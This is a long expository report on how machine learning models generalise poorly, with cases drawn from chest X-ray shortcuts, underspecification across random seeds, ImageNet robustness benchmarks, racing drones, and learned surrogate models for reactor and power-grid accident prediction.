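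A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

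Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove such clues either. At Mount Sinai, a network classified portable X-rays as coming from the wards or the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

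#### COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Several groups took their images of infected patients from one source and all their other images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design by training networks on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, and on the NIH's X-rays of other patients. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

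The researchers also did the reverse and trained networks on the Valencia data, in which the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. This should have left fewer differences for the networks to exploit, but they again did well on held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. Simpler models showed the same drop in performance, as did models tested only on infections that a radiologist could see in the X-ray. The latter result makes it unlikely that a change in the meaning of the label caused the drop.

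DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out what the networks had relied on. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual images, so they show that the shortcuts existed but not how often they determined a diagnosis. Other tests found that the networks could also detect real signs of disease in the lungs.

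A test at a new hospital does not reliably expose shortcuts. For example, the difference in patient positioning was present in both datasets, so a model that used it would keep some of its accuracy when moved from one to the other. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, less than even the external scores suggested. The final paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that the models had used text markers and patient positioning specific to each dataset.

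Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of several COVID-19 datasets for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. The search found both in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. But such a search covers only the shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, more data is not always a remedy either, and shortcut learning is a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically usable models.

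### Hidden subgroups

A shortcut can work at every hospital and still make a model useless for its purpose. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" therefore show patients who already have a drain, and a drain can be much easier to see than the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect drains and then miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. Tests at other hospitals might not reveal the fault, because doctors there use drains too.

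An average would hide this. Suppose that, of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 have a drain and 20 do not. The model detects the collapsed lung in 76 of the patients with a drain (95%) and 8 of those without (40%), so it detects 84% overall. Although that may look good enough to use, the 80 treated patients already have a diagnosis, and the model misses 12 of the 20 who need one.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification. It arises because one label, such as "collapsed lung", covers several subgroups of patients that look different. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. They describe three ways to find the subgroups: adding more detailed labels, examining the model's errors for patterns, and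 using an algorithm to cluster the images without labels. The first requires testers to know which subgroups matter. The other two can find subgroups that nobody had listed, but only if the data contain enough examples of them.

Accident records may have a similar flaw, since they often include the response to the accident. If operators started a backup pump during most recorded leaks, a model may learn to recognise the pump starting. It would then do well on the records but give no warning until the operators had acted.

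### Underspecification

A dataset that contains shortcuts may not lead every model to the same mistake, because the outcome can differ each time developers run the same training program. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that one set of published instructions could produce "a whole range of models" because of randomness in training. The researchers therefore audited hundreds of models.

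D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this variation systematically in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early data determine this difference but not the two values separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about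 4.5% in the second. The forecast therefore depends on which values the fitting program happened to start from.

#### The experiments

For large neural networks, nobody can list the rules that fit. D'Amour and colleagues instead sampled them as follows:

1. Keep the training data, the design of the network and the training procedure fixed.
2. Train several copies that differ only in a small, arbitrary detail, usually the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights.
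3. Confirm that the copies have almost the same held-out score.
4. Compare them on stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that the application requires.

If every copy did equally badly on a stress test, the likely cause would be the data or the network design. Large differences between copies indicate that training did not determine how they behave on the test.

| Task | Copies | Held-out result | Stress test result |
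|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Decide whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0–96.5% correct | Correlation between the model's choices and the share of women in each job: 0.26–0.51 |
| Rate how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87–0.90 | Correlation between the model's ratings and the share of women in each job: 0.3–0.7 |

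In the two language tasks, the stress tests measured reliance on gender stereotypes. Some copies relied on these stereotypes much more than others, and the more accurate copies did not reliably do so more. A developer who saw only the held-out scores would have no reason to prefer one copy to another.

The medical results are closer to a safety application. One network predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the hospital records of 703,782 American patients. These records also reflect hospital routines. Most patients have blood tests in the morning, so a test at another time can mean that a doctor is already worried. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and the versions had similar scores on held-out data. When the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant,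 the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their warnings, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A version trained without any time information did just as well on the held-out test, so the network did not need to rely on timing to predict accurately.

In another experiment, researchers trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were fewer photographs from the new camera, but the researchers calculated that this was unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for a network that classified skin conditions. Its accuracy for particular skin types varied from copy to copy, but most of that variation could have been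 due to chance.

#### Why this differs from a mismatch between training and use

The usual explanation for such failures is that the most accurate rule in training is different from the most accurate rule in use. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information missing from the photograph, such as the patient's history, so the most accurate model for the training data has to use them. But they will be absent when the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient. Every well-trained copy should learn this mistake, and a model that ignores the ink will score lower on held-out data.

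In underspecification, different rules fit the training data equally well, so this conflict does not arise. Suppose a real sign of disease and a shortcut each give the right answer in 95% of training cases. A model can then use either without losing accuracy, and small chance differences in training determine which it uses. If the real sign were right in only 90% of cases, training would favour the shortcut every time, as in the ink example. Many real problems probably involve both underspecification and this conflict.

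Where training and use conflict, developers have to change the data or accept a lower test score. If the problem is only underspecified, they can add a requirement, such as that the model ignore the time of day, in principle without lowering the test score. But they have to know which requirement to add, and they may not know this for an accident that nobody has foreseen.

Underspecification also limits what a safety test can establish. As D'Amour and colleagues point out for language models, a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to the training procedure that produced it. If a developer retrains a network on the same data with a new seed, the old result may no longer hold. In *Artificial Intelligence in PET*, Sitek, Ahn and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for makers of medical scanners or computer chips, called this a very difficult problem for their industry.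 They expected tests on varied real-world data to reduce the problem but not eliminate it, so they stressed the need to keep monitoring a product after its release.

### Searching for the alternative rules

Changing the seed finds only a few of the possible rules, because training tends to return to the same easy features. To find others, Teney and colleagues trained several networks at once on the same data and added a penalty whenever two networks responded to the same features.

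The penalty uses each network's input gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The penalty is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between two networks' gradients. It is 1 when the networks respond to the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 when the gradients are at right angles. On its own, this penalty produced trivial differences, with each network relying on a few isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore kept the networks sensitive only to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

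Eight networks were trained this way on the four-picture collages, with some fine-tuning afterwards. For each picture, one of them worked well. The best scores were 99.7% for the handwritten digit, 90.9% for the house number, 81.4% for the clothing and 67.4% for the vehicle, close to those of networks trained directly on the test conditions. The training data contained the information needed for all four pictures, but ordinary training had left three-quarters of it unused.

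The method also improved tumour detection in tissue images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The best of 12 models averaged 82.5% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. But the researchers used correct labels from the new hospitals to pick the best model, and could not have identified it without them. They estimated that fewer than 1,000 labelled images would be enough to choose well. A hospital could reasonably label that many, but there are no examples to label for a type of accident that has never happened. The search can still be useful then, because disagreement between models that fit the data equally well shows where the data do not determine the answer.

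### Does a better test score mean better performance elsewhere?

The evidence so far suggests that held-out scores are a poor guide to behaviour in new conditions. However, researchers have often found that models with better held-out scores also do better on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues, is named after this pattern. When the two scores are plotted against each other, with one point for each model, the points lie close to a line. If the pattern held everywhere, developers could make models safer in new conditions just by improving their held-out scores.

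The pattern appears in the results of D'Amour and colleagues, who tested the 50 copies of a standard image network alongside 30 copies of a larger one that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The larger network was more accurate on both tests. On the ordinary test, it averaged 86.2%, compared with 75.9% for the standard network. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, it averaged 52.0%, compared with 25.9%.

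Within each group of copies, however, the relationship was weak, and a copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict how well it would handle distorted images. For ObjectNet, the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.22 among the standard copies, not clearly different from zero, and a moderate 0.47 among the larger ones. In a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one ordinary test, and their accuracy there had almost no correlation (0.07) with their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut.

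Both findings can be true. A large difference in ordinary accuracy, such as that between two generations of models, usually comes with a difference in accuracy in new conditions. Among models with similar ordinary accuracy, other properties determine how they behave in those conditions. A developer can therefore use ordinary accuracy to choose a type of network, but not to approve a particular trained copy.

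Sometimes the relationship reverses. In the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues, the training set with the greatest imbalance gave the best internal score and the worst score in Indiana. Teney and colleagues argue that there is no theoretical reason for the two scores to be correlated, so any correlation must come from regularities in real data whose limits nobody yet understands. They accept the correlation as a rule of thumb, but it is hard to apply to rare accidents because developers need labelled accident cases to find out whether the scores are correlated and, if so, how.

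### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Most of the studies above tested networks that are small by current standards. Developers now usually start with a large model already trained on a vast range of text or images. Shortcuts still occur in these models, although such varied training might be expected to weaken them because a feature that works in one dataset often fails in another.

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) describes a shortcut in the ImageNet photographs, where networks learned to associate watermarks with the category "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the test images reduced accuracy by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models tested. One older network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The large pretrained models also relied on the watermark, although the average drop was much smaller than the older network's.

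Language models can still acquire shortcuts during further training. A 2026 experiment trained Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available models, to tell positive from negative opinions, using sentences whose capitalisation gave an artificial clue to the answer. When 99% of the training data contained the clue, Llama's accuracy on sentences without it was 49.0%, about the level of guessing, compared with 93.2% when the training data contained no clue. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Few real datasets contain so consistent a clue, so these results from an extreme case don't show how common the problem is. However, COVID-19 datasets that took infected and uninfected patients from separate sources came close to that extreme.

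Tests on unfamiliar data can miss such shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compares question-answering models' results on these tests with the shortcuts the models are known to use. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar datasets were worse at revealing the shortcuts than an ordinary held-out test, partly because they contained the same shortcuts as the training data. The X-ray studies had the same problem with patient positioning. A new dataset is a useful check on a suspected shortcut only if the shortcut no longer predicts the answer in that dataset.

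Shortcuts remained a major concern in medical imaging in August 2026, when *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* reviewed recent attempts to prevent them. One attempt adds recordings of radiologists' eye movements to the training data to show the model where the relevant signs are. This method depends on experts who already know where to look. Equivalent guidance is harder to supply for a new kind of accident, or for an agent whose training leaves its goal ambiguous, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

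## Failures when only the appearance changes

New cases that differ only in appearance are the easiest to test, because the correct response stays the same. Researchers can blur labelled photographs or move the objects in them, keep the labels, and count how many of a model's answers change. The image-recognition networks of the 2010s made many more mistakes after such changes, including some changes that people cannot see. Larger and more varied training sets have since reduced many of these drops in accuracy.

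### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

One of the mildest changes is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made such a set for ImageNet, in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They followed the original recipe as closely as they could:

1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the original source, and used only pictures that people had uploaded at about the same time as the originals.
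2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select every one that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.
3. They mixed original ImageNet pictures into the grids to find out how often the workers selected those.
4. For each category, they drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, then checked the labels by hand.

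Every model tested did worse on the 10,000 new pictures, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. In a similar test with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories, scores fell by 3 to 15 points.

Chance could not explain the drop, because a test of 10,000 pictures is accurate to about one point. Another suspect was overuse of the old test, which developers had relied on for years when choosing models. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the results lay close to a line:

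new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old test scored about 11 points higher on the new one. This rules out the most worrying form of overuse, but it doesn't rule out a loss that affects every model equally.

The remaining explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder despite the matching. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same candidates to see how much the choice of pictures mattered.

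| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet the choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points. That is about the same as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the networks that came after AlexNet.

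Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a flaw in the matching. They compare it to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is tossed ten times and only the fair coins that land heads every time are kept, the two groups have identical records, but the fair coins will still land tails half the time in later tosses. Similarly, some Flickr pictures scored well with ten workers by luck. The original ImageNet pictures had passed an earlier round of selection, so their high scores were less likely to be luck.

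In a simple version of their model, if n workers rate each picture, a share c/(n + c) of the new test set is effectively drawn from the unfiltered pictures, where c depends on the pool of candidates. If c is 4, the share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty. Engstrom and colleagues had forty workers rate each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new ones were harder to recognise. After correcting for this, they could not explain about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points.

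The correction removes most of the evidence that models do badly on new pictures that are just as easy as the old ones, but the finding that accuracy depends heavily on how easy the pictures are still holds. Selection frequency is only a rough guide to how easy a picture is. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that workers may readily select a picture that contains several objects and confuses a model. The way pictures are chosen for a safety test can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, since the images that a car's camera records during an accident are not selected for being easy to recognise.

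### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, degraded the ImageNet test pictures in 15 ways, including electronic noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. They applied each at five strengths, which made 75 versions of the test, and called the collection ImageNet-C. They scored each network against AlexNet:

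corruption error = (network's error rates added over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's error rates added over the same five)

ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had an average corruption error of 77%, meaning it made roughly 77 mistakes on corrupted pictures for every 100 by AlexNet. On clean pictures it made only 55 for every 100. Its advantage was largest for changes in brightness (57 for every 100) and smallest for the blur of frosted glass (89). Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each network lost compared with its own clean score. Networks had made almost no progress on this measure since AlexNet, so newer ones did better in conditions such as fog mainly because they were more accurate overall.

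Training on one type of corruption gives limited protection against others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur still failed on other types. A developer who adds fog to the training data can't assume the model will also work in smoke.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the criticism that ImageNet-C makes models look less robust than they would be in many applications. The benchmark gives a model no chance to adjust to a corruption, whereas a camera in fog takes thousands of foggy pictures that the software could use to adjust. This criticism is fair for weather that lasts for hours, but it applies less when a stone cracks the lens a second before the car has to brake, because the software has little time to adjust.

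Lohn's tests of altered pictures showed that accuracy tends to fall gradually as a corruption gets stronger. Developers can therefore try to find the level of corruption at which a system should stop operating. But accuracy is an average over many pictures, and the system's answer for a single picture can change abruptly.

### Shifts of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured such abrupt changes with six networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They recorded how often a network's top prediction changed when they moved a picture by one pixel, a shift people cannot notice. When they cropped the pictures as developers do in training, the predictions of two versions of ResNet-50 changed 6% and 14% of the time. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, the figures rose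 to 20% and 29%. Enlarging a shrunken picture by one pixel also changed many predictions.

These were convolutional networks, whose design should make an object's position irrelevant. They apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so moving an object should move the responses without changing them. Some networks then add up the responses from all positions, which should cancel the effect of the move. But most networks discard the responses at some positions along the way to save computation, which is called subsampling.

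In a simplified version of Azulay and Weiss's example, a detector responds to a dog's ear at one of six positions in a row, and the network keeps only positions 1, 3 and 5.

| Step | Ear at position 3 | Ear at position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's responses | 0 0 1 0 0 0 (total 1) | 0 0 0 1 0 0 (total 1) |
| Keep positions 1, 3 and 5 | 0 1 0 (total 1) | 0 0 0 (total 0) |
| Blur the responses first, then keep positions 1, 3 and 5 | 0 2 0 (total 2) | 0 1 1 (total 2) |
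| Subtract 1 from the blurred result and set negative values to 0 | 0 1 0 (total 1) | 0 0 0 (total 0) |

Without blurring, the ear disappears when it moves by one position. Blurring spreads each response over neighbouring positions and makes the totals equal again. But neural networks apply steps like the one in the last row after almost every layer, which can bring the difference back. Subsampling also accumulates: one of the tested networks reduced the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its design guaranteed the same answer for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

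A network could still learn to ignore position, because developers train it on randomly placed crops of each picture. Azulay and Weiss found that networks did learn this, but only for pictures like those in the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame, so nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers appear in close-up, facing the camera. The researchers rated how typical each test picture was by its similarity to the ten closest training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical pictures, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

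They tried three remedies:

- **Blurring before subsampling:** a shift still changed the answer for about 15% of the shrunken pictures.
- **More varied placement in training:** this helped mainly with the kinds of placement that the network had practised.
- **No subsampling:** this made a network completely indifferent to shifts with no loss of accuracy, but it takes too much computation for large images.

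The same lesson about training applies to other harmless changes. People ignore a change in lighting because they know it does not turn a dog into something else. A network ignores it only if its design guarantees this or its training penalises the wrong response.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Such a small alteration can work partly because a typical image network combines about 150,000 input numbers, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the output.

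Adversarial examples measure a network's worst-case performance, while tests such as ImageNet-C measure its average performance. Most accidents involve no attacker, so average performance under realistic changes is usually more relevant. Networks withstand random changes much better than deliberate ones of the same size. The errors found by Azulay and Weiss are more troubling than adversarial ones, because Azulay and Weiss applied the same shift to every picture without searching for one that would cause an error.

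Training against deliberate attacks does not reliably help with natural changes. Recht and colleagues tested one network trained this way on their new CIFAR-10 pictures, and it lost about as much accuracy as other networks with the same original score. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that a different defence, which attackers had already bypassed, still made a network's answers considerably more stable under ordinary changes.

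### Unusual poses and backgrounds

Photographers' habits also affect which side of an object appears in a picture. To remove this effect, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions for how to turn each object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. A chair might lie on its back on a bed, for example. The test has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet. On those 113 kinds, networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Additional training on ObjectNet pictures helped only a little, so the networks needed more than a few examples of the new style.

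Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that part of this drop came from other objects in the pictures. Many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room, and a network that names the table instead of the teapot on it is marked wrong. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 pictures and ran six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Adding 30 points to the published scores would still leave a gap of at least 15 points. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people would struggle to identify, although people named about 95% of the objects correctly in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues.

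Computer-generated images let researchers change an object's pose and nothing else. *Objaverse* (2022) describes a test that shows each object from 12 random directions against a plain background. ResNet-50 recognised 21.4% of the individual views, but 43.9% of the objects from at least one view. Having twelve attempts inflates the second figure, because it gives a network more chances to guess correctly. According to *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), networks do worst when an object is turned 90° from its usual position. Some of these views are hard for people too, especially when the object points straight at the viewer or hides an identifying detail such as the face of a watch.

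### Racing drones

The National Academies describe a drone that beat human champions until somebody altered the track, but the example is poorly documented. They cite *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) for the victory and no source for the defeat, so it is unclear how much the track changed or how large the humans' advantage was. The learned pilot won in time trials in Zurich in June 2022, with help from external cameras that tracked the drone and gave it almost perfect information about its position.

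*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairer contest. The drone, Swift, relied on its own camera and motion sensors and won 15 of 25 races against three champions who had practised on the track for a week. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. This may be the half-second that the National Academies describe as a lead over the Swiss champion, but the best human time was set by Alex Vanover, a former world champion.

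A change of track could be a problem for Swift because its training included corrections specific to one track. Swift first learned to fly that track by trial and error in a simulator. The researchers then flew it around the real track, recorded how its sensor readings and movements differed from the simulated ones, and trained it further with those differences included. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if its surroundings no longer look as they did in training, for example under different lighting, whereas human pilots cope with such changes. Swift had also never learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do.

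Unlike a change in lighting, moving a gate changes more than appearance, because the drone has to follow a new path. The aim and the physics stay the same, so a pilot with a general skill can work out that path, but learned pilots often lacked such a skill. *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024), from the same Zurich laboratory, reports that agents that beat champions fail on new layouts and need complete retraining.

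Randomly varying the layout in training was not enough to fix this, and an agent trained that way completed only two of six test tracks. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second learning system that moved the gates during training to create tracks that were difficult but still possible. The resulting agent completed all six. Compared with agents trained only on a single track, it was slower on one track (10.2 seconds per lap against 7.4) and faster on another (7.5 against 9.2).

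Learned pilots have since won races outside their home laboratory. In 2025 MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, beat three former world champions at a race in Abu Dhabi, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. The organisers supplied the drone hardware and designed the track, according to Zhang (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, so the software had to adapt to both. Zhang does not say whether the team retrained the software for that track. Rearranging the track just before the start would be a harder test and a closer parallel to an accident.

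### Larger training sets and the errors that remain

Most of the networks in the photographic tests above date from 2012 to 2018 and learned from little more than a million ImageNet pictures, so their error rates do not describe current models. Radford, Kim and colleagues demonstrated the effect of broader training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained a model, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and compared it with a conventional network that scored the same on the ordinary ImageNet test.

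| Test | Conventional network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP scored 4 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the conventional network scored 44 points lower. The two models were equally accurate on ImageNet, so ordinary accuracy cannot explain the difference.

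CLIP correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a classic test, fewer than a very simple program did. Its training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that broad training mostly works by reducing the number of unfamiliar inputs, and they did not conclude that they had solved the problem. Large models also keep some shortcuts, such as the watermark that led networks to label images as cartons.

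A lower error rate is less reassuring if the remaining errors happen in emergencies, and none of these tests gives more weight to dangerous errors. Some of the results suggest that errors would concentrate in accidents, at least in the older networks. Small shifts changed these networks' answers mostly in untypical pictures, and crash scenes are among the least typical. A fallen cyclist or an overturned lorry is a familiar object turned by about 90°, the angle at which networks performed worst. The three networks in Azulay and Weiss's test of typical pictures also had similar failure rates, which Azulay and Weiss attribute to the shared training data, so one network may be a poor backup for another.

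How long an error lasts also matters. A car can often tolerate a wrong answer in a single image, but if the cyclist's pose causes the error, it may recur in every image until the car reaches the cyclist. Broader training can help with such errors because the internet contains many photographs of fallen cyclists and overturned lorries, although it contains very few instrument readings from reactor accidents.

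## Predicting accidents in nuclear plants and power grids

Developers usually train models of reactor accidents on simulations, which solve physical equations step by step. One simulator, MAAP, calculates how temperatures, pressures and water levels change in a damaged reactor. A surrogate model is a fast learned model that imitates a slow simulation.

Engineers want such models partly to prepare for accidents, which may require comparing tens of thousands of ways an accident could unfold. At that scale, the simulator's running time becomes the main constraint. Operators could also use fast predictions during an accident, when readings change quickly and one alarm follows another. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) cites Three Mile Island as evidence that a single misjudgement or late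 response can quickly make an accident worse.

Grid operators have a similar problem. A fault such as a short circuit can throw generators out of step with one another and lead to a blackout. To predict whether it will, a simulator has to calculate the generators' motion in very small time steps. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) used simulations of 22 faults on a test grid with 68 buses, the junctions where lines and equipment connect. The simulations covered 120,000 operating states for each fault and took an estimated 147 hours of processor time. A large real grid can have hundreds or thousands of faults worth checking.

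In *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed machine learning in a neighbouring field, the study of how neutrons behave in reactors, and concluded that the models need to generalise better. The severity of this weakness depends on what changes between training and use.

### A control system trained on one pump failure

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, built a system called NAMAC that recommends actions to reactor operators. They tested it on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, in which two pumps push liquid sodium through the core to cool it. In the accident they studied, pump 1 slows to half its normal speed over 50 seconds, and pump 2 can speed up to compensate. NAMAC responds in four steps:

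1. A small neural network estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from three sodium temperatures. The study assumes that no sensor can measure the fuel temperature directly.
2. A program lists the available settings for pump 2. Each consists of a new speed and the fuel temperature at which the change should begin.
3. A second neural network predicts the highest fuel temperature that each setting would lead to.
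4. NAMAC recommends the setting with the largest margin below a safety limit of 685 °C. If no setting keeps the fuel below the limit, it recommends an emergency shutdown.

This worked well when the accident matched the training data. Ten seconds after pump 1 began to slow, NAMAC recommended running pump 2 at 150% of its normal speed immediately. The fuel peaked at 655.5 °C, below the predicted 664.1 °C. Without action, it would have reached 698.8 °C.

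The data for training and testing the networks contained about two million points, but they all came from the same pump failure. The 1,024 simulations varied only the speed of pump 2 and when it began to speed up. The networks could therefore learn how the response affects the outcome, but they had no examples of how the speed of the failure itself affects it.

Lin and colleagues then tested NAMAC on three sets of pump failures. For each failure, NAMAC predicted whether the fuel would stay below the limit, and they compared this prediction with the simulator's result.

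| How fast pump 1 slowed | NAMAC's errors |
|---|---|
| At the same rate as in training, but for a different time and to a different final speed | None |
| More slowly, down to a tenth of that rate | It predicted "unsafe" for 10% of safe outcomes and "safe" for 10% of unsafe ones |
| Faster, up to ten times that rate | It predicted "safe" for at least 40% of unsafe outcomes |

A false "unsafe" may cause an unnecessary shutdown, but a false "safe" is more dangerous because operators may believe they have dealt with the problem while the fuel heats past its limit. Lin and colleagues therefore expect a stricter limit on false "safe" results. These were most common in the fastest failures, which also leave the least time to notice a mistake. At ten times the training rate, a pump loses half its speed in five seconds, and in some tests NAMAC spent ten seconds collecting readings before it recommended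 anything.

The researchers measured these error rates with one of NAMAC's safeguards switched off. Normally, after operators act, a checker keeps comparing the predicted temperature with the latest estimate and recommends a shutdown if the two differ too much. The researchers expect it to catch false "safe" predictions. However, the estimate comes from the diagnosis network in the first step, which also becomes less accurate when the failure is unfamiliar. If the estimate and the prediction are both too low, the checker may find no discrepancy.

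Separate tests of the two networks suggest that this concern is real. When pumps failed faster or slower than in the training data, the diagnosis network's typical error stayed within the permitted 30 °C only if the researchers had stopped training early, before the network fitted the training data very closely. The prediction network's error exceeded 30 °C on unfamiliar failures no matter when they stopped training.

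The conditions were otherwise favourable. The same simulator produced the training data and stood in for the reactor, so the tests included no mismatch between the simulator and a real reactor. Sensors were perfect in the main tests, and the simulated reactor paused while NAMAC calculated. In another test, the researchers disabled one of the three temperature sensors, and the estimated fuel temperature began to swing widely 10 to 20 seconds later.

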